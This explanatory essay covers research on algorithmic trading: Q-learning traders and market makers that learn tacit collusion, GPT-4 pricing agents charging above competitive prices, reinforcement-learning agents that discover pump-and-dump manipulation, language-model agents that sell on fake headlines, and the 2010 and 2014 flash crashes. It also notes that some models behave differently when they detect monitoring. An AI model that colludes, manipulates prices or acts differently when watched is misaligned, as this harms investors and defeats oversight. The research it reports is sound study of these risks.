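Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth 6 more than its current price, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. Both pay the final price. If one buys x units and the other buys y, the one who buys x earns

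x × (6 − x − y).

When the two traders compete, each buys 2 units. Their purchases raise the price by 4, so each unit is worth 2 more than it cost, and each trader earns 4. Neither can earn more by changing only its own order, since buying 1 unit or 3 units would earn it only 3.

If they acted as one trader, they would buy 3 units in total, or 1.5 each. The price would rise by only 3, and each would earn 4.5. The people who sell to them would lose 9 in total instead of 8. The price would also contain less information, because it would move only halfway to the asset's value instead of two-thirds of the way.

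This restraint is hard to keep up. If one trader buys 1.5 units, the other does best by buying 2.25.

| | Price rise | First trader earns | Second trader earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both buy 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| First buys 2.25, second buys 1.5 | 3.75 | 5.06 | 3.38 |

If the traders met only once, both would give in to this temptation and end up back at 2 units each. Traders who meet in every round have a reason to resist it. A trader who buys 2.25 units gains 0.56 once but, if the other trader responds by competing, loses 0.5 in every later round. Two such rounds outweigh the gain for a trader who values future profit almost as much as present profit. Holding back for this reason is tacit collusion, and it doesn't require the traders to communicate.

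The example holds price impact fixed at 1 per unit. A real market maker would adjust it based on how much information the orders seemed to contain.

### How a program learns from its own profits

Most research on whether programs can learn this restraint uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can recognise, such as last round's price, and a column for each action, such as an order size. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. After each round, the program updates one cell:

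new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation).

The forgetting rate, α, sets how much weight the latest round gets. The discount factor, ρ, sets how much later profits count. With ρ at 0.95, earning 4 in every round is worth 80, because 4 + 0.95 × 80 = 80, and earning 4.5 is worth 90.

If bad luck turns one round's profit into a loss of 6, an α of 0.1 lowers the estimate from 80 to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × (−6 + 76) = 79. An α of 0.01 lowers it only to 79.9.

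The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks one at random to learn about the alternatives, but less often as training goes on.

Good luck and bad luck therefore have different effects. Suppose the table rates another action at 79.5. With α at 0.1, one unlucky round lowers the original action's estimate to 79, and the program switches. That estimate then stays uncorrected, because the program updates only the actions it takes. After a lucky round, the program keeps choosing the same action, and the estimate drifts back to 80.

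### Traders that learn to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which two Q-learning programs act as informed speculators. They trade with noise traders, a market maker, and investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is low. Each round has a new asset, which pays out at the end of the round. Before ordering, each program sees exactly what the new asset will pay, along with the previous asset's payout and price. It then chooses one of 15 order sizes. The programs can't communicate.

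The researchers ran each version of the market 1,000 times and scored the results from 0, the profit of competing traders, to 1, the profit of a perfect cartel. When there was very little noise trading, the average score was about 0.75, and the programs earned about 10 per cent more than competing traders would. In the two-trader example, the traders would reach that score by buying 1.75 units each, which would raise the price by 3.5 instead of 4.

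To find out why the programs did not compete, the researchers pushed the price against them with an unexpected order. After a very small push, the programs carried on as before. After a larger one, both traded aggressively in the next round, by about the same amount regardless of the push's size, and then returned to small orders. They did the same when the researchers forced one program to place a large order. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the score fell to zero. This is good evidence that the threat of punishment kept the programs from competing.

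The programs reached this behaviour without any concept of punishment. Early in training, when both order almost at random, large orders are profitable and get high estimates. As the programs experiment less, both place large orders, and the estimates for those orders fall towards the profit they would earn under competition. The estimates for small orders hardly change, because the programs rarely place them. After a moderate price move, small orders eventually become the best-rated choice. They keep the next price move moderate, so the pattern repeats. After a big price move, large orders remain the best-rated choice, which works as a punishment.

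With a lot of noise trading, the programs still earned more than competing traders, but for a different reason. When the researchers forced one program to place a larger order, the other did not react. A large order loses a lot when noise traders push the price the same way. After a few such losses, the program stops placing large orders, so it never corrects its low estimate of their profit. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". Dou told Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, that the programs "just believed sub-optimal trading behavior as optimal".

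Between these two extremes, profits came closer to the competitive level. When few investors ignored the news, punishment also failed at every level of noise. Informed traders in such a market have to trade cautiously anyway to avoid revealing what they know, so they can infer too little from the price about what a rival did.

In the paper's settings, the punishment pattern dominated only while the standard deviation of noise traders' orders was below about 3 units, compared with an average order of a little over 100 units from one program. Learned caution took over once the standard deviation was above about 20. Few real markets are likely to have so little noise trading, so learned caution seems the more realistic of the two.

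### What the restraint costs other investors

In the low-noise market, each program earned about 54 per round, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. If the programs earned 10 per cent more than competing traders, competition would have given them about 49 each, so only about 10 of the 108 lost came from the programs not competing. In the high-noise market, the programs also earned 54 each, while the investors who ignored news lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

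These amounts are transfers, so any loss to the market as a whole has to come from lower liquidity and less informative prices. Dou and colleagues find that collusion causes both. They measure informativeness by comparing the variance of the speculators' orders with that of the noise traders' orders. In the two-trader example, this measure drops by about 23 per cent when orders fall from 4 units to 3.5.

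The simulation can't show how much that matters. Each asset pays out at the end of the round, so everyone soon learns what the speculators knew, and by Hirshleifer's test it makes little difference whether the price reflected it a moment earlier. Holding back from trading on information about a company's long-term prospects could do more harm, because managers and lenders might act on the wrong price for years. But higher profits could also lead speculators to do more research, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. The experiment leaves this effect out because its speculators get their information free.

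Learned caution can also be useful. In discussion slides that share the paper's title, Yang cites his own simulation of currency crises, in which Q-learning speculators attacked the currency less often and so set off fewer crises.

### Market makers that stop undercutting

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, studied market makers instead of speculators. As in the Glosten–Milgrom example, the clients know more than the market makers. A share is worth either 4 or 0, with equal probability. Each client asks two Q-learning programs for a price and buys one share from the cheaper one if the price is low enough. To the client, the share is worth its true value plus a personal amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 5. Each program chooses among 139 possible prices and learns what it earned before the next client arrives.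 A run has one million clients.

Two competitors who knew these odds and how clients decide, but not what the share would be worth, would charge about 2.68. This is more than the share's average value of 2 because clients are more likely to buy when it is worth 4. The programs settled at 4.97 on average and ended above the competitive price in all 1,000 runs.

The programs stopped too early because the gain from a lower price was hard to detect. If both charge 5, each earns an average of 0.30 per client. A program that cut its price to 4.90 would earn 0.59, but its profit from each client would be 0, 0.90 or 4.90, with a standard deviation of 1.71. It would need about 140 clients before the difference between 0.30 and 0.59 was twice its standard error. Random experiments gave each price only about 90 tries, although the programs also tried every price several times early in training.

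These programs keep no record of past prices, so they can't punish a rival for undercutting, and Colliard and colleagues therefore rule out tacit collusion. Dou and colleagues use "collusion" more broadly, including for similar behaviour among their speculators. The distinction doesn't change what the customer pays, but it matters when choosing a remedy. Hiding past prices would prevent punishment, but it wouldn't help a program that has never learned that undercutting is profitable.

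Here we know the share's value, the price and the spread of clients' personal amounts, so we can calculate the effect on the total gain. For every 100 clients who ask for a price, the approximate results are as follows.

| | Competitive price (2.68) | Average learned price (4.97) |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who buy | 45 | 29 |
| Market makers' profit | 0 | 60 |
| Clients' gain | 183 | 98 |
| Total gain | 183 | 159 |

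Clients lose about 84, of which 60 is a transfer to the market makers. The other 24 is lost to everyone, because 16 clients who would have bought at the competitive price no longer do. This reduces the total gain by about 13 per cent. Clients in this simulation disagree widely about what the share is worth to them, so the figure does not carry over to a real market.

In Colliard and colleagues' experiments, the programs charged more when clients' personal amounts varied more, although in theory the price should have fallen. Better-informed clients widened the spread but reduced the market makers' profit per trade, because profits became less erratic, which made undercutting easier to learn. Adding market makers also brought prices closer to the competitive level, although in standard theory two are enough to reach it. Colliard and colleagues note that Brogaard and Garriott found in 2019 that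 spreads on Canadian shares followed a similar pattern as more high-frequency firms entered.

Colliard and colleagues found that a firm would not profit from letting its program experiment for longer. Experimenting means quoting poor prices to real clients. If the program learns to undercut, the rival program eventually lowers its price too, and both firms earn less.

### Petrol stations and language models

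Economists first studied this problem in ordinary goods markets. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning sellers learn to charge more than the competitive price, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). The sellers keep the price up by punishing price cuts, without communicating. Each seller could see earlier prices, as the speculators could in the low-noise market. The evidence from electricity markets is more mixed. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), a study of programs that trade large orders, reports that Seredyński and Tsaousoglou forced simulated bidders to deviate and found that temporary punishment and then recovery followed in only some market set-ups.

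The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues had no record of which stations bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as much more frequent price changes. In the 2020 version of their study, the software had no effect on margins where there was only one station. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if one adopted it and rose by 28 per cent if both did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which suggests that the programs, or the people using them, needed time to learn. The researchers could not identify the algorithms, so the study does not show that they were Q-learners.

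Language-model agents start with a lot of knowledge about prices and competition, so they may not need a long period of trial and error. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in simulated markets. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and small changes to the wording of their instructions affected how much more. Anand and colleagues (2025) found that language models coordinated less than Q-learners. Both findings can be true, because agents that coordinate less than Q-learners can still charge more than the competitive price.

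Language models' sensitivity to wording makes it hard to say what they do in general. It also means a firm may unintentionally influence how hard its agent competes, for example by telling it to think about long-term profit.

### Is it collusion, and would it last?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. They define collusion by behaviour, as traders earning more than they would by competing, although each could gain for a while by deviating at the others' expense. Brown has a fair point about ordinary usage, and whether a firm should be liable for something nobody intended is a separate question. But the clients in the market-making simulation lose 84 under either definition.

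His title also suggests that holding back is normal, and to some extent it is. In the two-trader example, even the competing traders buy only 2 units each and leave the price 2 below the asset's value. A trader who buys little may just be avoiding price impact. Restraint counts as collusion only when it goes beyond what serves each trader's own interest, and an outsider would have to know what the traders knew to measure that excess.

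Another objection is that the programs took too long to learn. In Dou and colleagues' experiments, the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds before their behavior stabilized. At one round a second, 20 million rounds would take more than three years of US trading hours. Yang asks whether anyone would train a program for so long, whether there would be enough data, and what would happen when market conditions changed during training.

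This is a serious problem for the punishment result. A firm could train its program in a simulator instead, but the program would then learn to respond to the firm's guess about its rivals. Programs that different firms trained separately might not restrain one another when they met. The problem is less serious for the market-making result, because there the price stopped falling after roughly 20,000 clients. The programs ended closer to the competitive price when they experimented for longer, so shorter training would probably make customers worse off.

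The experiments also used simple and mostly identical programs. To test whether the similarity mattered, Dou and colleagues gave the two speculators different forgetting rates, from 0.001 to 0.1. Both kinds of restraint persisted in most of these combinations. Dou and Goldstein say in Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets* that similar algorithms help collusion but are not necessary for it. Still, both programs were Q-learners with the same information and the same set of possible orders, so they differed much less than two trading firms probably would.

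A stronger challenge is that a rival could use a better program. The cautious programs in the high-noise market are easy to exploit because they do not react when someone else trades more. In the two-trader example, a better trader could buy 2.25 units against the cautious trader's 1.5 in every round and keep earning 5.06. In the simulations, a program with a low forgetting rate did very well against one with a high rate, and some scores rose above 1, which is more than an equal share of a perfect cartel's profit. When both programs had the lowest forgetting rate, the score fell to about 0.1, so nearly all of the collusive profit was gone.

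Dou and colleagues reply that firms might avoid this contest. When they let the programs choose their own forgetting rates, the programs often settled on high ones, even though either could have gained by switching alone. Such restraint is therefore possible, but a trading firm's engineers can keep an improvement secret for months, and a new firm has no share of the collusive profit to lose. In the low-noise market, the score fell once there were four or more speculators, so more competitors did weaken the restraint.

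Whether agents compete also depends on what their designer rewards. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), a program competing against another in a zero-sum setting captured much of the customers' trading and narrowed average spreads. Two programs in such a setting can't both gain by colluding, because any gain to one is a loss to the other. Rewarding a program for market share instead of profit may therefore produce more competition, although few firms would want to give up the profit.

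### From simulations to real markets

In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein argues that experiments on programs are a better guide to real markets than experiments on people. People may act differently in a laboratory than in a real market because they know they are in a laboratory, but programs "do not know the difference between the two". He considers the results "quite credible" as evidence about real markets, including results in which more advanced programs learn to manipulate prices together.

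He is right that a Q-learning program has no information about whether it is in an experiment. Given the same table and the same inputs, it will do the same thing anywhere, but a real market would give it different inputs. Its rivals would use other methods, firms would enter and leave, and the amount of noise would change from day to day. The results depend heavily on such details. For example, in the market-making simulation, letting the programs quote in finer price steps could widen the spread, because they then tried each price fewer times. Foucault told the Atlanta Fed panel that he and his colleagues found it very difficult to predict how their algorithms would behave, even though what the algorithms do is easy to describe.

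The argument is even weaker for language-model agents. Brunnermeier notes that in controlled tests some models have behaved differently when there were signs that they were being monitored or tested. Those tests do not show how common this is in ordinary use, but an agent that competes properly in a test may not do so in a market.

Direct evidence from financial markets is hard to get. Reinforcement learning has reached these markets, since the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it. According to Dou and colleagues, the commission's former chair Gary Gensler said that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. But Goldstein acknowledges that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they cannot check Gensler's claim.

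They could look for traces in prices, as Assad and colleagues did with petrol. Colliard and colleagues suggest one such trace. When the risk of trading with better-informed clients rose, their programs soon raised prices because the old price had become less profitable. When the risk fell, the old price became more profitable, so the programs kept it and clients did not benefit. A dealer market where spreads widen quickly after bad news and narrow slowly afterwards would fit this pattern. It would not be proof, though, because economists found the same asymmetry in the prices of ordinary goods long before sellers used learning algorithms.

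## Can agents profit by moving prices themselves?

Programs that learn to hold back keep the price from reaching an asset's value. A trader can also make money by pushing the price past that value.

An informed speculator buys an asset because it is worth more than its price, so price impact is a cost that makes the remaining purchases more expensive. A manipulator relies on price impact to create a false price, gets other people to trade at it, and then gets out. Economists test for manipulation with a round trip, a series of trades that starts and ends with no holding. If a trader who knows nothing about the asset can expect to profit from a round trip, the profit must come from the trades' own effect on the price.

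Suppose a share is worth 100 and an order moves its price by the square root of the number of shares traded, so 1 share moves it by 1 and 4 shares move it by 2. Each order trades at the average of the prices before and after it. A trader buys four shares one at a time, which raises the price to 104 and costs 408. The trader then sells all four in a single order. The price falls only to 102, so the shares sell at 103 each and bring in 412. The buyers paid 12 more than the shares were worth, the earlier sellers received 8 more, and the trader keeps the remaining 4. If price moves were proportional to order size, the sale would have returned the price to 100 and brought in 408, leaving no profit.

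In real markets, a trade's price impact usually grows less than proportionally with its size. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) put a reinforcement-learning trader into a simulated market with this property and required it to hold nothing at the end of 21 rounds. Without knowing the price rule, it found profitable versions of the "pump and dump", in which a trader buys to push the price up and then sells. When prices were moderately noisy, it did better than a method that knew the correct formula but had to estimate its parameters from the same amount of data. The formula-based method did better in calm markets, and neither method worked in very volatile ones.

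The test favored the program. Its market used an exponent of 0.1 instead of the 0.5 in the example above, so an order 100 times larger moved the price only 1.6 times as far. And because the program had to end every round trip with no holdings, it could earn money only through manipulation. The result shows that a program can learn to manipulate from little data, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a program managing a pension fund would gradually start to do so.

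### What a false price does outside the market

Among traders, manipulation at best transfers money, and the effort spent on it is wasted. The larger loss can come when someone outside the market acts on the false price. Suppose a company announces a plant that will cost $50 million and be worth $45 million. The managers are unsure about it, but a manipulator pumps up the share price, and they take the rise as investors' approval. If they build the plant, society as a whole is $5 million worse off, no matter how little the manipulator made. Dou (2025) describes the same sequence in his slides on AI trading, where less informative prices distort decisions, which lowers companies' value.

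*Feedback Effects*, by Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2015), shows why other traders may not correct such a price. When managers learn from the price and act on it, the company becomes more valuable, which raises the profit from buying on good news but lowers the profit from selling on bad news. If a short seller who knew the plant was a mistake pushed the price down, the managers would cancel the plant. The shares would then be worth more, which would reduce the short seller's profit.

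Prices also affect how much capital a company can raise. In the model of *Trading Frenzies and Their Impact on Real Investment* (2014), speculators who rely on the same signal move the price together, which changes the supply of capital to the company and therefore its real value. This gives each speculator more reason to rely on that signal, even if it is a poor one.

### Riding the crowd

Many investors buy because prices have been rising, a habit economists call positive feedback trading. In 1990 the economists J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann built a model in which well-informed speculators make prices less stable when such investors are in the market. The older argument was that these speculators would steady prices, since they make money by buying low and selling high.

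Suppose a share trades at $100, and news that will come out tomorrow makes it worth $110. Feedback traders will buy half a unit tomorrow for every dollar the price rose today, and everyone else will sell one unit for every dollar the price exceeds the share's value. If nobody learns the news early, the price stays at $100 today and rises to $110 tomorrow, and the feedback traders don't buy because the price didn't rise today.

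Now suppose some speculators learn the news today. They know that any rise will bring in the feedback traders tomorrow, so they keep buying until the price reaches 120. A rise of 20 makes the feedback traders buy 10 units, and everyone else will sell them those units only if the price is 10 too high. When the price returns to 110, the feedback traders have lost 100. Although the speculators' information was accurate, they made the price less accurate than it would have been a day later without them.

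### Programs that plan ahead

The 1990 model has many speculators, who don't have to cooperate. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), Dou, Goldstein and Ji study a market with only a few. The other traders are positive feedback investors, and arbitrageurs who trade against mispricing but have limited funds. The speculators are reinforcement-learning programs. The simpler Q-learners that learned restraint only reacted to past results, but these programs also have a planning module that lets them anticipate how an order now will change the prices they face later.

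Goldstein describes how, after good news, the programs push the price up past the new value, then sell until it falls back there. The numbers below are invented to show who pays. The share is worth 110 after the news, and there are two speculators.

| Stage | Trades | Gains and losses, with the share worth 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | Speculators buy 200 shares at an average of 106, and the price rises from 100 to 112 | Investors who sold without knowing the news lose 800 |
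| Overshooting | Feedback investors buy 100 shares at an average of 118 from arbitrageurs, who then run out of funds | Feedback investors lose 800, and arbitrageurs gain it if they can wait |
| Coordinated selling | Speculators sell their 200 shares to feedback investors at an average of 118, and the price drops to 110 | Feedback investors lose another 1,600 |

The speculators make 2,400. They would have made 800 by just buying and waiting for the news to come out, which is the ordinary profit on information. The other 1,600 comes from people who followed a price the speculators had pushed up. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

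The arbitrageurs' gain is less certain than it looks in the table. They have borrowed shares and sold them at 118. If the price rises to 125 before it falls, their lenders may demand more money than the arbitrageurs have, forcing them to buy the shares back at a loss. A related paper by the same three researchers, listed in the American Economic Association's *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026), models bubbles that last because arbitrageurs fail to coordinate to correct them.

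The plan is harder to keep up than ordinary restraint for two reasons. Once the price is far above the share's value, each speculator wants to sell before the other does. And if one speculator never joins in the buying, no large bubble forms, so the other has little to punish it with. In the simulations, the programs overcame both problems without communicating, by learning layered rules in which a price beyond some threshold triggers the next step.

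In the earlier two-trader example, competing and restrained traders both left the price short of the asset's value. Planning programs would push the price past that value and then bring it back. This adds volatility and, according to the slides of Goldstein (2026), a "crash-like reversal" when the programs sell together. He gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so his account doesn't show whether planning costs other investors more than restraint does.

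The result also depends on strong feedback trading, the condition under which the programs settled on creating bubbles. In a market with few trend followers, the programs would have few buyers, and followers who lose money this way every few months may stop following. But AI may add new followers. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), which studies bubbles in markets simulated with AI agents, counts feedback trading among twenty features of the agents' reasoning and tests how changes to their prompts alter the market's behaviour.

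### One large trader against twenty thousand

A single program can learn a similar cycle on its own. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) trained a program acting as an institution to maximise its return in a simulated market with 20,000 small traders. The small traders were more likely to buy after the price had risen for five days. The institution spent about 26 days buying, then 38 days pushing the price up, partly by buying and selling at the same time, which created the appearance of demand. It sold over the next 130 days, waited 28 days and started again.

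The manipulation made money in all 20 runs, but the average return was a modest 37.7 per cent over 2,000 trading days (about eight years), or about 4 per cent a year. Simultaneous buying and selling was unnecessary, since the return rose slightly, from 36.7 to 39.7 per cent, when it no longer moved the price.

In a simplified set of equations for the same market, the cycle was almost as large without the small traders, but it vanished when price impact was proportional to order size. So this cycle, like the four-unit round trip, depends on price impact not being proportional to order size, while the planning programs' bubbles depend on followers.

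With the small traders gone, the institution trades against a formula that fills every order and never adjusts to its losses. The market in Tsaknaki and colleagues' experiment works the same way. Square-root impact describes how prices respond to ordinary large investors, but a market maker who lost money to the same customer in every cycle would probably start quoting that customer, or everyone, a worse price. These simulations therefore show where a market would be vulnerable if its prices responded mechanically, and they probably overstate how long the profit would last.

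Agents can learn to keep prices too high without selling at the peak. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) analyses a market maker that controls liquidity and a trader that chooses how much to buy or sell. When each tries to increase its own wealth, a broad class of simple learning rules leads them to prices that stay above what the asset is worth. A program whose reward values its holdings at the market price is rewarded for keeping that price high, even if it could never sell all its holdings at that price.

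### A manipulator, an arbitrageur and a herd-follower

To compare types of trader, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained an arbitrageur, a manipulator and a herd-follower on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. All three programs were rewarded for risk-adjusted returns after trading costs. The arbitrageur was also penalized for volatility and frequent trading, while the manipulator was rewarded for trading a lot and the herd-follower for holding more when the price had been rising.

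Aldridge and colleagues counted the hours in which each program's own holdings lost more than 2 per cent. The herd-follower had the most such episodes, but they were short, while the manipulator had the fewest and longest. The arbitrageur's returns were the most volatile where it traded. The researchers conclude that regulators shouldn't treat volatility by itself as a sign of harm.

That conclusion is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Each program trained alone on recorded prices, which its trades could not change, so the "manipulator" could not manipulate anything and was just a program inclined to trade. It lost its own money, which doesn't show that the market was harmed. The results also come from a single training run per set-up over about 1,750 hours, roughly ten weeks, and the researchers judged how long the bad episodes lasted by looking at charts. In two of the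 three currencies, one version of the arbitrageur learned to hold nothing. Aldridge and colleagues call these results motivating evidence and propose putting all three types in a shared market next.

### Moving the price with a false story

A manipulator can also move a price without buying, by planting false information. In August 2000 a man who had bet on a fall in the shares of Emulex, a maker of network equipment, issued a fake press release about the company, and its market value fell by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Anyone who sold in those minutes lost money to whoever bought.

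Language-model agents look easy to fool in this way. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 published designs and found none that both checked where a report came from and compared it with other sources before trading. They then gave three current models a shareholding and a fake headline. All three sold all their shares, and they did the same when shown the Emulex release.

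A language model that rated the same designs disagreed with the researchers on 53 per cent of them, so the ratings involve a good deal of judgement. The selling test is firmer evidence, but it tested only the models' decisions, and a firm could check those before any order reaches the exchange. When many agents read the same headline, how far the damage spreads depends on how alike the agents are.

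### What did the program intend?

Manipulation law was developed for people and often depends on intent, most clearly in the case of spoofing. Suppose a trader wants to sell 10 contracts at a higher price. The trader offers to buy 500 just below the market, other traders take this as a sign of demand and raise their prices, and the trader sells the 10 and then cancels the 500. For US futures markets, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade happens.

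The law needs something like intent to identify spoofing because honest market makers also cancel most of their orders, usually just to update their prices. The difference is that the spoofer never meant the 500 to trade.

In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, which he had done with a computer program. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act like a decoy. The trading records were consistent with this. About a third of Coscia's small orders traded, but fewer than one in a thousand of his large ones did.

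If a learning program had arrived at the same pattern, the records would look the same, but there would be no such witness. The owner could truthfully say that the only instruction was to make money. Inspecting the program wouldn't establish intent either, because a Q-learner only holds a table in which "place a large order, then cancel it" has a high score in some situations. Tsaknaki and colleagues see this as a challenge to rules designed around human intent, and Goldstein raises the same problem for collusion, where regulators have looked for communication or a shared plan.

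The gap may be narrower than it sounds. An owner who has seen the logs and leaves the program running can no longer claim ignorance. Courts also infer intent from patterns of behaviour, as the Coscia evidence shows. Investigators can rerun a program, which they can't do with a person. If it cancels its large order whenever that order is about to trade, whatever the news, then the order was effectively a decoy to other traders. The European Union's market abuse rules already rely less on intent, because they cover trades and orders that give false or misleading signals.

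The planning programs pose a harder problem than the spoofer because they trade on true information and are willing to complete every order they place. An informed speculator who buys on good news and takes profits after a rise does much the same thing. The difference is how far the price went past the share's value, and nobody can observe that value at the time.

### What nobody has seen yet

People have used programs to manipulate real markets, but no one has documented a learning program that discovered manipulation by itself in a real market. Nor has anyone traced a bubble to separately trained programs that coordinated without communicating. Some of the conditions for such manipulation exist, since price impact grows less than proportionally to trade size and small investors chase recent performance. But a program that learned by trial and error in a live market would have to lose its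 owner's money on many failed bubbles before it created a profitable one.

The lack of cases is only weak reassurance as long as researchers cannot see who uses learning programs. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* reports the central bank's worry that models might learn that market stress is profitable. Brunnermeier adds that agents can learn how people respond while people may be unable to anticipate the agents, which leaves people in the position of feedback investors. Regulators with account records could at least look for groups of accounts that repeatedly buy together just after news and sell together to trend followers soon afterwards. That search would also find honest speculators taking profits, so regulators would need to check what the price did next in each case.

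## What did flash crashes show about automated trading?

Prices can also collapse when nobody is trying to move them. On 6 May 2010, in what traders now call the Flash Crash, US share-index futures fell sharply and recovered in a little over half an hour. The main official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the CFTC, the US futures regulator, wrote with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator.

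### From 2:32 to 3:08

Bad economic news from Europe had made investors nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers had trouble finding buyers, according to CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton in *Crash Cart* (2010). At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

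At first high-frequency traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the contracts. The arbitrageurs sold shares or index funds at the same time, which spread the selling to the stock market. But the high-frequency firms didn't want to keep their contracts and began selling them to one another. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

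This affected the fund's program, which sold more when volume rose, as if higher volume meant the market could absorb more. If investors traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If fast traders added 20,000 to that volume by passing contracts among themselves, the program would sell 2,700, even though no new buyer had appeared. On the day of the crash, it had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45.

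At 2:45:28 standing buy orders totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the quantity at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, though traders could still place and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. By 3:08 it was almost back to where it had started.

Many individual shares kept falling after futures prices had started to recover. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some of them, but orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after futures trading had resumed. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

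### Did fast traders make it worse?

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, across more than 15,000 accounts. They identified intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold all day and held little at any time. They labelled the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the other 190 or so as market makers. They classified the accounts using only the first three days, so behaviour during the crash couldn't affect the labels.

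The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought, so the high-frequency traders and market makers could have absorbed less than a fifth of the difference. Most of it went to traders who could hold more, probably because they were selling shares to offset their futures.

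The researchers then estimated, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as the price moved. The market makers' pattern changed during the crash, and some of them did not trade that day. The high-frequency traders' pattern did not change significantly while the price was falling.

A 2010 draft of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, concluded that high-frequency trading seemed to have made the fall worse. The published version reports that high-frequency trading firms sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the trading pause, while the price fell further, but it makes no causal claim because prices and holdings affect each other.

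The fast firms could have made the crash worse without changing their behaviour. On an ordinary day, a firm that reaches its limit and sells 2,000 contracts finds buyers close to the current price. When most buyers have left, the same sale moves the price much further, so a trading rule that is normally harmless can do considerable harm.

High-frequency traders' normal trading may also have driven others away. They started 58 per cent of the buying in the last 100 contracts before a price rise, compared with 34 per cent overall. This pattern is consistent with sniping, which costs slower market makers most when prices change quickly.

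The cause of the crash is still in dispute. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same main title, argues that the arbitrage link between the futures and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken, which would have cut the seller off from buyers in the stock market. The data firm Nanex argued that the seller's program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would make it hard to blame, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available.

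US prosecutors also accused the British trader Navinder Sarao of contributing to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have detected spoofing, because their data contain only completed trades. More than one of these explanations may be true, so it is unsafe to treat the fund's order as the whole cause.

### A crash with no large seller

On 15 October 2014 the market for US government bonds had a similar shock, but no large order explained it. This time prices jumped, so yields fell. A bond's yield is the return a buyer earns by holding it until it matures. Staff of the U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other agencies reconstructed what happened.

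At 8:30 a.m. the government reported slightly weak retail sales. The ten-year yield fell 11 basis points in 25 minutes, though a surprise of that size would normally move it by 2. Starting at 9:33, it fell another 16 basis points in six minutes without any news, then recovered most of that fall in the next five. A fall of 16 basis points raises the price of a ten-year bond by roughly 1.4 per cent. The yield had moved over a wider range on only three days since 1998, each with a major policy announcement.

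Between 9:30 and 9:45 the quantity on offer was about 20 per cent of its average for that time of day, although trading volume during the price swing was 6 to 10 times normal. Banks widened their spreads and for a while offered almost no bonds for sale on the main electronic platforms. The fast trading firms kept their spreads narrow but offered much smaller quantities, which accounted for most of the drop in the quantity on offer.

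Treasury & Risk's *Banks called out for treasuries volatility* (2015) reported that a group representing high-frequency firms replied that its members had kept providing liquidity at tight spreads. The regulators' data support this. But those spreads applied to small quantities, and a fund with $100 million of bonds to trade would have had to accept prices far from the best one.

The staff found no single cause. The quantity on offer fell in the hour before the sudden swing, but traders were probably already reacting to the morning's volatility. Trading never stopped, and the main platforms did not cancel any trades.

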